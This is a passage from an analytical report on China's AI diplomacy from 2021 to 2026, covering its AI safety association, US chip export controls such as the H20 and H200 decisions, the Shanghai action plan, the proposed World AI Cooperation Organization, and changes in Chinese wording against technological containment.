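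The most substantial technical work came from one member, Shanghai AI Laboratory, which worked with Concordia AI to publish a framework for managing frontier risks and tests of Chinese and foreign models. Their methods were similar to British and American ones, and the laboratory used testing software from the British institute. This was progress in Chinese safety testing, but there is little reason to think it depended on the association.

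### Working body or diplomatic front

Geopolitechs was the most sceptical at the start. It called the association "not even a concrete organization", noting that it had no secretariat or executive body, and said it was unlikely to test models soon. It said the loose structure suggested that Beijing either had not decided how to handle AI safety or preferred to leave things as they were.

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) were more hopeful. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, they called the association's emergence a pivotal moment for Chinese governance of frontier AI. Its leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao. An official from the state planning commission has publicly confirmed the government's support. People with that standing could raise concerns about extreme risks with China's leaders.

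The two sides disagree more about the association's prospects than about the facts. The AI Frontiers article, by the same three writers, concedes that as of October 2025 the association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. It describes the association as an "engagement platform" that had taken little substantive action. In 2024 the Communist Party had called for an AI safety "supervision system", and many observers expected a body that would test models domestically. Judging by its first eight months, the association was mainly a diplomatic front, although several of the institutions behind it did serious work.

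A diplomatic front could still be useful because it gave other countries an obvious Chinese counterpart. The lack of such a counterpart may have been one reason for China's absence from the international network of safety institutes. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), published shortly before the launch, argued that Washington could work with Chinese safety organisations even without a national institute. It recommended cooperating on subjects such as incident reporting, on which China already had rules, rather than on technical research. Research into how models work had sometimes led to more efficient designs, which would especially help Chinese developers who were short of chips.

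The US chip controls soon complicated cooperation with the association more directly, although China had not decided to withdraw. In March 2025 BIS put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the association's eight members, on the Entity List. The listing does not forbid researchers to talk about safety, but the limits are unclear on technical subjects, and AI Frontiers expects the listing to discourage exchanges.

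### A higher rank and an easier text

China's participation continued in Paris and in some respects grew. It sent a more senior representative than before and introduced a new association meant for dealing with foreign institutes. The December and January rounds of chip controls did not stop the association's launch. Nor was the association a hurried response to the latest rules, since a website with the same Chinese name existed by September 2024, according to DigiChina.

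But the summit was a fairly weak test of whether chip controls drive China away. The January rules came from an administration that had left office by then, and a boycott would have punished France. The host also partly explains why China sent a higher-ranking official. The organisers at Bletchley and Seoul had kept China out of the leaders' sessions, while in Paris Zhang joined heads of state and government at the main event.

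China stood out largely because the United States had changed its position. Under Biden, the United States had signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, but in Paris it refused a milder one. China could then look like the more cooperative power by signing a statement that suited it anyway. Chinese media used the contrast. Cao (2025), in *China pursues AI to benefit all*, presented the American absence as a reason Xi's 2023 Initiative had become more relevant.

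According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts at the summit saw the network of safety institutes as an American effort to set testing standards without China, and doubted that the new US administration would change this approach. They worried that continued exclusion would push China to build a separate system of AI governance with its own standards. Five months later, in Shanghai, China proposed its own international AI organisation.

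## The H20 reversals, the Shanghai action plan and the proposed AI organisation

In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip in China without a licence. It reversed that decision in July and arranged to take a share of the revenue in August. It then tightened other controls in September, suspended one of them in November and offered China a much better chip in December. On 26 July, a conference in Shanghai published the Global AI Governance Action Plan, and China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Several of China's earlier moves in AI diplomacy had come soon after new American restrictions, but these came just after Washington had relaxed one.

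### Why the H20 had been legal

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the October 2023 limits on computing power and performance density. It cut down the processor used in its H100, which made the H20 3.3 to 6.7 times slower than the H100 in AI work, according to Tom's Hardware. But the limits did not cover memory, and the H20 had 96 gigabytes with a bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3,350 gigabytes a second for the H100.

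Fast memory matters most for inference, the stage at which a trained model answers users. The H20 can read about 4,000 gigabytes a second from memory, so with a 60-gigabyte model it can produce at most about 67 pieces of text a second for one user, compared with about 56 for the H100. The H20 was much weaker for training, which depends more on raw computing power.

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance ordered more H20s as demand grew for DeepSeek's cheap models, Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Biden administration officials, who had considered restricting the chip, estimated that losing it would make advanced models three to six times more expensive for Chinese companies to run, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025).

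On 9 April 2025 US officials told Nvidia that it now needed an export licence for the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, the speed of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two, according to a filing by Nvidia (2025). The requirement partly restored the use of link speed as a test, which BIS had dropped in 2023.

The officials said that Chinese buyers might use the H20 in a supercomputer, a use that US rules had restricted since 2022. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued that this had probably happened already, because Tencent had installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model. Nvidia expected the new requirement to cost it up to $5.5 billion.

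### The July reversal and the revenue deal

Late on 14 July, Nvidia announced that the US government had assured it of licences for the H20 (Fortune, 2025). US officials gave two main reasons for the reversal. Some argued that Huawei already offered comparable chips, and that selling the H20 would keep Chinese developers reliant on American technology and deprive Huawei of customers. Others presented the reversal as part of a trade deal. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said, "As the Chinese deliver their magnets, then the H20s will come off."

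Beijing publicly indicated that the H20 was not part of any deal. Either side could have had reasons to distort the facts, since Lutnick needed to show that the US had gained something in return for a concession and China did not want to look dependent on an American chip. But China's treatment of the H20 over the following weeks makes its denial fairly believable.

On 11 August, President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from chip sales to China, according to the Associated Press' *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025). The legal basis was doubtful. The Congressional Research Service noted that the US Constitution prohibits taxes on exports and that a separate law stops BIS from charging fees for considering or issuing export licences.

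The deal also had little immediate effect. Some Chinese customers had licences by 27 August, but Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under them, according to its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia's finance chief said the government expected to receive its 15 per cent but had not published a regulation requiring it.

### Beijing discourages purchases

On 31 July, five days after the Shanghai plan came out, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor safety risks" in the H20. It claimed that Nvidia had the technology to locate its chips and switch them off remotely, and cited a call by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such backdoor, as Tang (2025) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*. The regulator's worry had some basis, since two members of Congress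 had introduced a bill in May that would require high-end chips to include mechanisms for detecting smuggling, and Trump officials were looking into location tracking.

Chinese authorities sent notices to companies discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government or national security work. In some notices, they asked why the company had bought H20s instead of Chinese chips. They did not ban the H20, and Advisor Perspectives reports that Chinese companies still wanted it because Huawei could not make enough advanced chips. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, thought Beijing was using uncertainty to ensure Huawei could sell every chip it could make, while letting companies buy H20s to meet the remaining demand.

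In September Beijing went further, effectively blacklisting another chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and China's market regulator announced that Nvidia had broken the terms of a 2020 antitrust approval. According to the Congressional Research Service, China was reportedly also pressing Washington at the time to relax its limits on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its own AI chips.

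In objecting to the controls, China therefore wanted the parts and tools to make its own chips, not simply more American ones, and it was wary of finished chips that might slow that effort. An American offer of H20s was unlikely to win much Chinese cooperation on AI safety or anything else, and withholding them was unlikely to be the main reason China stayed away from safety talks.

### From the affiliates rule to the H200

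The US tightened other controls in September. BIS added 23 Chinese organisations to the Entity List. It also withdrew the permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix supply their named Chinese plants without individual licences, with effect from the end of the year. Its Affiliates Rule of 29 September immediately subjected many more firms to the controls by covering unlisted subsidiaries, which Chinese companies had used to avoid them.

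On 9 October China's commerce ministry announced new limits on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, chipmaking tools and weapons. Foreign companies would need Chinese licences even for some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths. The US uses a similar method to control foreign-made chips that contain US technology. The ministry also planned to review, case by case, exports for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses.

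Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule and China suspended its October rare earth limits, both for a year. According to IFP, Trump refused to include the B30A, a more advanced Nvidia chip, in the truce. The rare earth limits changed US chip policy more in three weeks than China's protests and World Trade Organization complaint had in three years, which helps explain why Beijing fought the dispute through trade measures rather than in AI forums.

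Trump then announced on 8 December that Nvidia could sell China the H200. It has the same processor as the H100 but more and newer memory, so it has several times the H20's computing power and is also better at inference. The US government would take 25 per cent. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials planned to collect this as an import tariff when the chips came from Taiwan to the United States for a security review before going to China.

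A US official told Congress on 24 February 2026 that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Beijing was encouraging companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary". In August 2026 Nvidia was still assuming no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China for the next quarter.

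### What the Shanghai action plan covers

Premier Li Qiang presented the plan at the World AI Conference, in a speech that also mentioned the supply of chips. The full text, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), has 13 points and is addressed to "all parties". It has no deadlines, budget or list of signatories.

| Point | Main proposals | Safety content |
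|---|---|---|
| 1. Opportunities | Faster digital infrastructure and wider use of AI | None |
| 2. Innovation | Joint research platforms, fewer technology barriers | None |
| 3. Industry | AI in factories, farms, hospitals and schools | None |
| 4. Infrastructure | Clean power, networks, computing power and data centres | None |
| 5. Open ecosystem | Open-source communities and shared documentation | Safety guidelines for open-source communities |
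| 6. Data | Lawful data flows and shared data sets | Privacy, data security and less bias |
| 7. Energy | Efficiency standards and low-power chips | None |
| 8. Standards | More work through international standards bodies | Security and ethics standards |
| 9. Public sector | AI in public health care, education and transport | Regular safety assessments |
| 10. Safety | Risk assessment, testing and emergency response | The whole point |
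| 11. United Nations | The UN as main channel, with a new panel and dialogue | Discussion of safe development |
| 12. Capacity-building | Infrastructure, joint laboratories and training | Mutual recognition of safety assessments |
| 13. Participation | Exchanges among companies, researchers and officials | Cooperation between companies on safety |

The plan is best understood as a development programme that includes a safety policy. Its first seven points are mostly about spreading AI and supplying what it needs: electricity, computing power, data and open-source software. Point 12 offers much of the same to developing countries. The safety policy, point 10, is slightly longer than any other point but makes up only about an eighth of the list.

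Point 10 calls for "timely risk assessment" and for measures to prevent and respond to the risks that governments find. It also calls for "categorized and tiered management", meaning stricter rules for riskier systems, and for a system to test and evaluate AI. China had proposed all of this before, and its papers had included tiered management since 2021.

The next, more useful proposal is for governments to share information about AI safety risks and threats and develop ways to respond to emergencies. China's 2022 ethics paper had recommended emergency procedures, which a government could have adopted alone, but sharing threat information requires cooperation. It could help even rivals, since a flaw discovered in one country's model may exist in another's. However, the plan does not name anyone to receive the reports or define what counts as an emergency.

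The rest of point 10 covers data security, privacy, safer development standards, and research to make AI easier to interpret. It also recommends open platforms for sharing good practice and ways to trace the use of AI services to prevent misuse. Much of this would apply as much to a bank's customer service system as to the most powerful models.

The action plan's main weakness as a safety document is that it mentions none of the extreme dangers China had acknowledged at Bletchley, such as loss of control and the misuse of biotechnology. It lists "controllability" among its aims but drops the 2023 Initiative's statement that AI must always remain under human control. China had not abandoned that principle, since its November 2025 white paper on arms control repeated it for weapons.

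In point 12, China suggests platforms for the mutual recognition of safety assessments, under which one country would accept tests done in another. This is more ambitious than it looks, because officials would have to agree on what to test and trust the results. But China offered it as help for developing countries rather than as an arrangement with the United States or Britain, where the leading Western developers and testing institutes are.

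### The timing of the plan

The Shanghai action plan appeared 12 days after Nvidia announced the H20 reversal and three days after the Trump administration published its own AI Action Plan. The timing could suggest that China was responding to one or both.

| 2025 | Chips and trade | AI diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April | Washington requires a licence for the H20 | |
| 14 July | Nvidia says it will receive H20 licences | |
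| 23 July | | US AI Action Plan |
| 26 July | | Shanghai action plan and WAICO proposal |
| 31 July | Chinese regulator summons Nvidia | |
| August | Washington approves H20 sales for a 15% share, and Beijing discourages them | UN sets up its AI panel and dialogue |
| 29 September | Affiliates Rule takes effect | |
| 9 October | China announces wider rare earth limits | |
| 30 October | Truce in Busan | |
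| 1 November | | Xi speaks at the APEC summit |
| 8 December | Trump announces H200 sales | |

The annual schedule of the World AI Conference explains the plan's release date better than either American decision does. The plan's 13 points, which range from water efficiency to public health care, would also have taken longer to draft and clear than the 12 days after the loosening. Chinese officials probably did most of that work between April and July, while the H20 was effectively blocked. If so, they went ahead with the plan despite the April restriction, and the loosening did not prompt it.

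The American plan helps explain how China's proposals came across abroad. It promised to export American AI, including chips, models and standards, to countries that joined "America's AI alliance". *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes the plan's diplomatic agenda as little more than countering Chinese influence in international bodies. China was promising the same countries training, open-source models and a larger say in the rules. That offer was attractive to governments with few AI chips or engineers of their own, even if China had not said how it would pay for it.

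### From the WAICO proposal to the treaty

China gave few details of WAICO in July 2025 beyond its purpose and a headquarters in Shanghai. Xi promoted it at the APEC summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November, two days after agreeing the truce with Trump. Trump had left before the leaders' sessions, so he was absent when Xi made his case to the other Pacific governments. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) includes the summit in its account of the preparations.

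Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The founding members include Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Pakistan, Indonesia and Serbia. Eight more countries, among them Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

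The clearest description of what WAICO can do comes from Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. One of its four purposes is to address the risks of AI collectively and promote safe and trustworthy systems. The agreement limits it to civilian AI and gives it six functions:

- Matching: a platform to connect members that need AI with members that can supply it.
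- Capacity-building: more international cooperation to help members develop and use AI.
- Rules and standards: aligning members' strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and sharing good practice.
- Research: scientific cooperation and joint work on open-source AI.
- Global governance: promoting it in step with the UN's own process.
- Partnerships: cooperation with other international organisations.

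None of these functions gives WAICO the power to test models, inspect laboratories, investigate accidents or punish anyone. WAICO could still do useful safety work under the third function, for example by persuading members to adopt the same testing standard. But members would have to consent, and the agreement does not appear to require them to.

A council of all members, supported by a secretariat, makes WAICO's decisions by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those voting. As Magliveras describes them, these rules do not give China a veto, but it will have plenty of influence as host and founder. Companies may contribute money if the council approves and the funding does not distort the organisation's aims. That condition will matter if AI developers fund WAICO, because it is supposed to align the rules they follow.

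The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. Magliveras worries that WAICO could begin work with very few full members and fail to grow. He also says it might produce binding rules for AI, which he thinks the UN is failing to do. That seems optimistic, since WAICO's listed functions are mostly matching, training and coordination.

Other specialists disagree about what WAICO is for. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Slovak research institute CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 sees it as a parallel institution through which China can make state control of information look normal. He argues that an organisation shapes international practice by training officials and setting standards, whether or not it replaces existing bodies. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS thinks WAICO mostly brings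 together AI aid that China already gives country by country.

The six functions fit Blablová's description better for now, because four of them could continue what China already does. Caster is concerned about what the third function may become, which nobody can judge until WAICO issues standards. Basu expects something in between, with China using WAICO to build agreement among friendly governments and then coordinate their positions at the UN.

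Some in China present the organisation partly in terms of the chip dispute. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts an open, development-minded path led by China with an American one centred on export controls. This contrast is too simple, because China also uses export controls. WAICO also offers China no obvious way round the American controls, because its members do not make the advanced chips that China lacks.

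### The UN panel and dialogue

China also backed two new UN bodies that it does not run. Point 11 of the Shanghai plan called for the "establishment and early operation" of an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly settled the terms of both in Resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, a month after the plan appeared. The panel's scientists assess the evidence on AI, and the dialogue is a regular forum for governments to discuss it. The dialogue first met in July 2026, the month of the WAICO signing.

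Neither body can make binding rules, as Magliveras points out, so China gave up little by supporting them. Caster notes that China prefers UN processes where governments make the decisions, rather than ones where companies and campaigners have a larger role, such as the Internet Governance Forum.

Still, a scientific panel could reach conclusions Beijing dislikes about Chinese models or about dangers it prefers to play down. China's request that the panel start early was a small commitment to a process outside its control. Basu thinks China increasingly believes it can control the UN, but his account of developing countries gives reasons to doubt that it can. He finds that they use Chinese technology and attend Chinese seminars without adopting Beijing's view of AI governance, and that many want human rights safeguards.

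### Whether engagement grew or moved

China did more AI diplomacy in 2025 than in any earlier year, and most of the growth was in a venue it controlled. It hosted the conference that published the Shanghai action plan, and it also proposed the AI organisation and chose its headquarters. The 2026 conference produced two further action plans, one on cooperation and development and one on ethics, and drew representatives of 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

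There is little evidence that China's engagement shrank elsewhere in 2025, which weakens the claim that it moved to Shanghai. China sent a vice-premier to the Paris summit in February and signed the statement there. The next summit in the series was not held until February 2026, in New Delhi, so China had no comparable summit to refuse for the rest of the year. The bilateral dialogue with the US had lapsed, but the new US administration had shown little interest in reviving it. China also supported the main new initiatives at the UN.

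The timing of China's activity also corresponds poorly to changes in the chip controls. China prepared the Shanghai plan during a restriction, published it during a relaxation, and kept promoting WAICO through the September controls, the October retaliation and the truce. The controls may have had a slower effect by strengthening the view in Beijing that China needed both chips and institutions that Washington could not take away. That is plausible, but China had supported talks on a new international AI body since 2023, and its wish to lead developing countries would have been reason enough to propose one.

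China's engagement with the most serious risks did not grow. WAICO does not include the United States, home to most leading frontier developers, so it cannot arrange the exchanges between rivals that would matter most if a model escaped control. It could do more about Chinese models, which are spreading quickly abroad because they are cheap and anyone can download them. Blablová notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones, and that WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged stricter testing of them.

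## How Chinese objections to containment changed in wording

China complained about technology barriers twice on 26 July 2025, in different tones. Premier Li Qiang warned against "technological monopolies, controls and blockage" when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025). In the action plan released there, which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same day, China asked governments only to "reduce and remove technology barriers".

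Chinese officials have objected to containment in most of their main AI statements since 2021, but they have varied whom they blame and for what. If the chip controls had turned China against AI safety talks, its language would probably have hardened after each round of controls, and the record only partly fits that pattern.

| Date | Statement | Audience | Objection | Does it name chips, supply chains or the US? |
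|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2021 | Paper on military AI | Members of a UN weapons convention | "overstretching the notion of national security" | No |
| 16 November 2022 | Paper on AI ethics | Members of the same convention | "exclusive groups and malicious obstruction" | No |
| 18 July 2023 | Speech by Zhang Jun | UN Security Council | "maliciously obstruct the technological development of other countries" | The US, as "a certain developed country" |
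| 18 October 2023 | 2023 Initiative | All governments | "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" | Supply chains |
| 15 November 2023 | Xi at Woodside | President Biden | US measures "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests" | The US |
| 15 May 2024 | Geneva readout | The public | "restrictions and repression" | The US |
| 1 July 2024 | UN resolution 78/311 | UN members, who adopted it | Asks for a "non-discriminatory business environment" | No |
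| 21 October 2024 | Speech by Fu Cong | UN Security Council | "contain the development of other countries" | Supply chains |
| 16 November 2024 | Xi at Lima | President Biden | Objected to US technology controls | The US |
| 19 December 2024 | Speech by Fu Cong | UN Security Council | "small circles targeting certain countries" | Supply chains |
| 26 July 2025 | Speech by Li Qiang | World AI Conference | "technological monopolies, controls and blockage" | Chips |
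| 26 July 2025 | Shanghai action plan | "All parties" | "reduce and remove technology barriers" | No |
| 24 September 2025 | Speech by Ma Zhaoxu | UN Security Council | "unilateralism and protectionism" | No |
| 17 July 2026 | Speech by Xi | World AI Conference | "overstretching the national security concept" | No |

### A complaint older than the chip rules

China objected to technology barriers in its AI papers ten months before the first round of US chip controls. In a December 2021 paper on military AI, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs opposed "drawing ideological lines" and stretching the concept of national security too far. It also called on governments to remove "man-made barriers" in science and technology, and said every country had a right to technological progress and the peaceful use of AI. By then, the United States had already restricted sales to particular Chinese companies,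 such as Huawei.

China's objection to "overstretching" national security is milder than it sounds, because it implies that some limits are legitimate. China itself restricts some exports on security grounds. Washington could in principle answer the complaint by narrowing its controls rather than dropping them.

The ethics paper of November 2022 is a useful comparison because China presented it to the same UN convention. Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, introduced both papers (Xinhua 2021; Xinhua 2022), and the first round of controls came between them. In the second paper, the Chinese government dropped the words about national security and instead opposed "exclusive groups" and "malicious obstruction". It was now accusing other governments of bad intent, and the mention of groups suggests that it was worried about Washington acting with its allies.

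The October rules may have caused this change, but national security is a more natural subject for a paper on weapons than for one on ethics, and much of the text was probably written before the rules. The new wording also did not yet mention chips or supply chains, although Xi had complained to Biden about cutting supply chains two days earlier in Bali.

### Supply chains and "a certain developed country"

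The wording became more specific in 2023. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July, Zhang accused "a certain developed country", clearly the United States, of pursuing "technological hegemony". He said it was building exclusive clubs, maliciously obstructing other countries' development and creating artificial barriers. The South China Morning Post led its report, *China hits out at 'a certain country'*, with the accusation rather than with his proposals on safety.

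Three months later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs addressed containment in two sentences of the 2023 Initiative. The first combined the earlier complaints, opposing ideological lines and exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. The second added an objection to disrupting "the global AI supply chain" through monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures".

"Unilateral coercive measures" is an established UN term for sanctions and similar pressure that a state applies without the Security Council's approval. Many developing countries object to such measures for reasons unrelated to AI, so the phrase let them side with China without taking a position on Nvidia's chips. It also implies a more basic objection than the 2021 wording about overstretch, which left room for the underlying concern to be legitimate, because calling a measure coercive suggests that the measure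 itself is wrong.

The official English version of the Initiative is milder than the Chinese. In the Chinese text, China opposes "maliciously obstructing" (恶意阻挠) other countries' AI development and "maliciously cutting off" (恶意阻断) the supply chain. The English omits "maliciously" both times and weakens "cutting off" to "disrupting". Someone who compared only the English documents would conclude that China had dropped its charge of bad faith after July 2023, but the Chinese text makes the charge twice. The translators may have softened the text for foreign readers or found the adverb clumsy in English. They did not soften the safety proposals, and the sentence about keeping AI under human control closely matches the Chinese.

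The attention to supply chains is probably the clearest effect of the chip controls on China's AI documents. By October 2023, after a year under the controls, China was describing measures much closer to them, though the Initiative does not mention chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries attacked the chip rules directly when they came out, but in texts on AI governance China restated the same grievance as a general principle that other countries could share.

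### Complaints made directly to Washington

Chinese officials have objected most directly in meetings with the Americans. Xi named the United States at Woodside, as did the Chinese readout of the Geneva dialogue.

The complaint in the Geneva readout has appeared in at least three English versions, all translated from the same Chinese summary. CGTN has "restrictions and repression", Global Times has "restrictions and suppression", and SecurityWeek's *In First AI Dialogue, US Cites 'Misuse' of AI by China* has "restrictions and pressure". "Repression" sounds the harshest because English speakers mostly use it for a government's treatment of its own people, but the word reflects the translator's choice more than the delegation's.

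### What the UN resolution left out

Seven weeks after Geneva, China put a much gentler text before the UN General Assembly. Besides the clause on a "non-discriminatory business environment", the introduction to resolution 78/311 notes with concern that unspecified "actions inconsistent with international law" could hinder AI innovation and global cooperation. China could apply this wording to the chip controls, since it had already argued at the World Trade Organization that they broke trade rules. Because the United States considers its controls lawful, it could accept the wording too.

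The resolution also calls on governments to "lift obstacles". The rest of the paragraph is about access to infrastructure, knowledge and skills, so the phrase refers mostly to poverty and poor connectivity, although it sounds like a reference to export controls. The wording was vague enough for China and the United States to co-sponsor the resolution while disagreeing about its implications. Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, promptly used the business clause against the US Treasury's investment proposal.

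### Fu Cong's two speeches at the Security Council

Fu made the harshest of the 14 statements to the Security Council on 21 October 2024, at a meeting about scientific developments in general. He said that "individual countries" were using national security as an excuse to "unscrupulously strangle" foreign high-tech businesses. He accused them of trying to protect their monopoly and contain others, and blamed them for destabilising supply chains. He also mocked the Biden administration's description of its policy as a "small yard and high fence", meaning strict controls on a narrow range of technologies. He said it had become a "large yard with Iron Curtain".

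Fu then went further, claiming that these divisions would do more harm to international peace and security than "the risks posed by technology itself". No Chinese official described containment as more harmful than the technology in any of the other AI statements. If Beijing believed this, lifting the controls would matter more to it than most AI safety agreements. But Fu was not dismissing the technology's dangers, since in the same speech he demanded that AI stay under human control "at all times" and that governments prevent machines from killing autonomously.

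Fu spoke to the Council again on 19 December, this time about AI, with Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, in the chair. Zhang (2024), in *China's envoy*, reports that Fu opposed "discriminatory barriers" and small circles aimed at particular countries. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026), in *Framing AI at the UN*, translate another passage, in which he criticized decoupling and the breaking of supply chains. He was still clearly protesting, but the reported passages contain nothing as strong as the October charge of strangling foreign businesses.

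The order of the two speeches fits poorly with the idea that rounds of controls set the tone. Fu made the harsher speech a year after the second major round and six weeks before the third. He made the milder one 17 days after the third, when China had a fresh grievance and the American secretary of state was present. China had already retaliated by then with a ban on mineral exports, so he may have had less need to make the point. The subject of the meeting probably mattered too, because the earlier debate was on science in general and gave him more room to talk about trade.

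A Security Council speech in September 2025 was milder still. Vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu opposed "unilateralism and protectionism" and asked for a non-discriminatory environment for science and technology, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). That account is a summary, though, and ministries often leave the sharpest lines out of summaries.

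### Li Qiang and the Shanghai plan

Li's speech and the Shanghai action plan are the best pair to compare because they came from the same government, on the same date and in the same place. Li said that monopolies and controls would make AI "the preserve of a few countries and a few enterprises". *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (Sobhan, 2025) calls this danger an "exclusive game". Xi had already warned the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024 that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people.

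Li also described an "insufficient supply of computing power and chips" as a bottleneck, without saying who had caused the shortage. He did not name any country in the speech (Bloomberg Tax, *China Premier Warns of AI 'Monopoly' as US Effort Quickens*, 2025). No other objection quoted here mentions chips. The action plan mentions them once, recommending low-power chips to save energy.

The wording of the speech and the plan likely differs because Li was speaking for China, while the conference addressed the plan to governments and companies everywhere. A Kenyan or Brazilian official can support removing technology barriers without appearing to take China's side against the United States. The chip controls did not change between the speech and the plan, so a change in them cannot explain the difference.

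### Where the 2023 Initiative does not fit

China complained in speeches and readouts but kept its complaints out of the resolution and the Shanghai plan, which were meant for others to support. The 2023 Initiative is an exception. China had it circulated to the whole General Assembly, so it plainly wanted broad support, yet the Initiative contains one of the most specific objections in any of these documents.

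The Initiative may be more strongly worded because no other country had to agree to it. China issued it in its own name, as it had the papers of 2021 and 2022. Resolution 78/311, which China worded more mildly, went through consultations in which any government could object to a phrase. The declaration China signed at Bletchley, whose drafting Britain had steered, contained no objection to containment.

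The need for consent explains the Shanghai plan less well, because the plan had no signatories and could have been as blunt as the Initiative. But it came out in the name of an international conference, and that may have required some restraint. Chinese officials may also have learned from the success of the 2024 resolution that mild language wins more support. The evidence that consent was the deciding factor is decent but limited, because only the resolution is a proper test of it.

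### A count of Chinese speeches at the UN

The fourteen statements are a small, hand-picked set. Most were chosen because they contain an objection or because the occasion was important, so they cannot show how often Chinese diplomats talk about AI without complaining. They also mix full texts with summaries and press reports, and official translations with unofficial ones. Even simple images can differ between English versions. In December 2024, Fu said that AI was not a "cake" for a small group, according to China Daily, while the translation in *Framing AI at the UN* uses "prize".

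Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, of the University of Lodz in Poland, collected the Chinese-language texts of 794 speeches from the website of China's UN mission, all given by Chinese diplomats at the UN in 2024 and 2025. They labelled 8,451 segments using seven thematic categories and counted how often the AI label appeared on the same segment as each of the others.

| Theme appearing with AI | Share of overlaps | Number of overlaps |
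|---|---|---|
| Development | 40% | 165 |
| Governance | 29% | 121 |
| Security | 13% | 54 |
| Society | 9% | 36 |
| Economy | 7% | 29 |
| Hegemony and the West | 2% | 7 |

Chinese diplomats thus seldom attacked Western hegemony when discussing AI, partly because the theme is rare in all their UN speeches, at under 3 per cent of the segments. But the pattern holds when the researchers add references to the United States, which raises the category to 7.6 per cent of the segments. This larger category coincides with AI only eight times, or about 2 per cent of the AI overlaps. China seems to keep AI somewhat separate from its dispute with Washington at the UN.

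The exact figures need some caution. The study's text gives 196 segments for hegemony and the West, while its table gives 232. Because there are only seven or eight overlaps, labelling a few segments differently would change the percentages a lot. More importantly, the count depends on what the researchers treated as hegemony. A demand for a "non-discriminatory environment" could easily be labelled as development or governance, although Chinese diplomats use it to criticise export controls. The study itself quotes Fu's December speech as an example of China's critical stance towards the West.

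The count also includes no speeches from before 2024, so it cannot show whether China's language hardened after October 2022. It covers only speeches at the UN, where China seeks votes. A similar count of China's readouts of meetings with American officials would probably give quite different results.

### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. His long speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), made the objection in one sentence, asking countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others". He did not mention chips, supply chains or the United States, though he said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) described the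 line on national security as a longstanding Chinese complaint.

The wording of Xi's speech is almost that of the 2021 paper, but China had never entirely stopped using it. Fu used it in his October 2024 speech. China's submission on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy that governments adopted in 2024, also opposed stretching security concerns to "contain and suppress" (遏制打压) other countries' development. The submission and Xi's speech use the same Chinese verb, 泛化, which means to apply something too broadly. Xi kept the reference to national security but left out containment and suppression.

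He had good reasons to be restrained and not to focus his speech on American chip controls. His audience included the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand and the UN Secretary-General, and he was offering developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years and a weather warning system for 30 of them. Beijing and Washington had also agreed in May to hold a new dialogue on AI.

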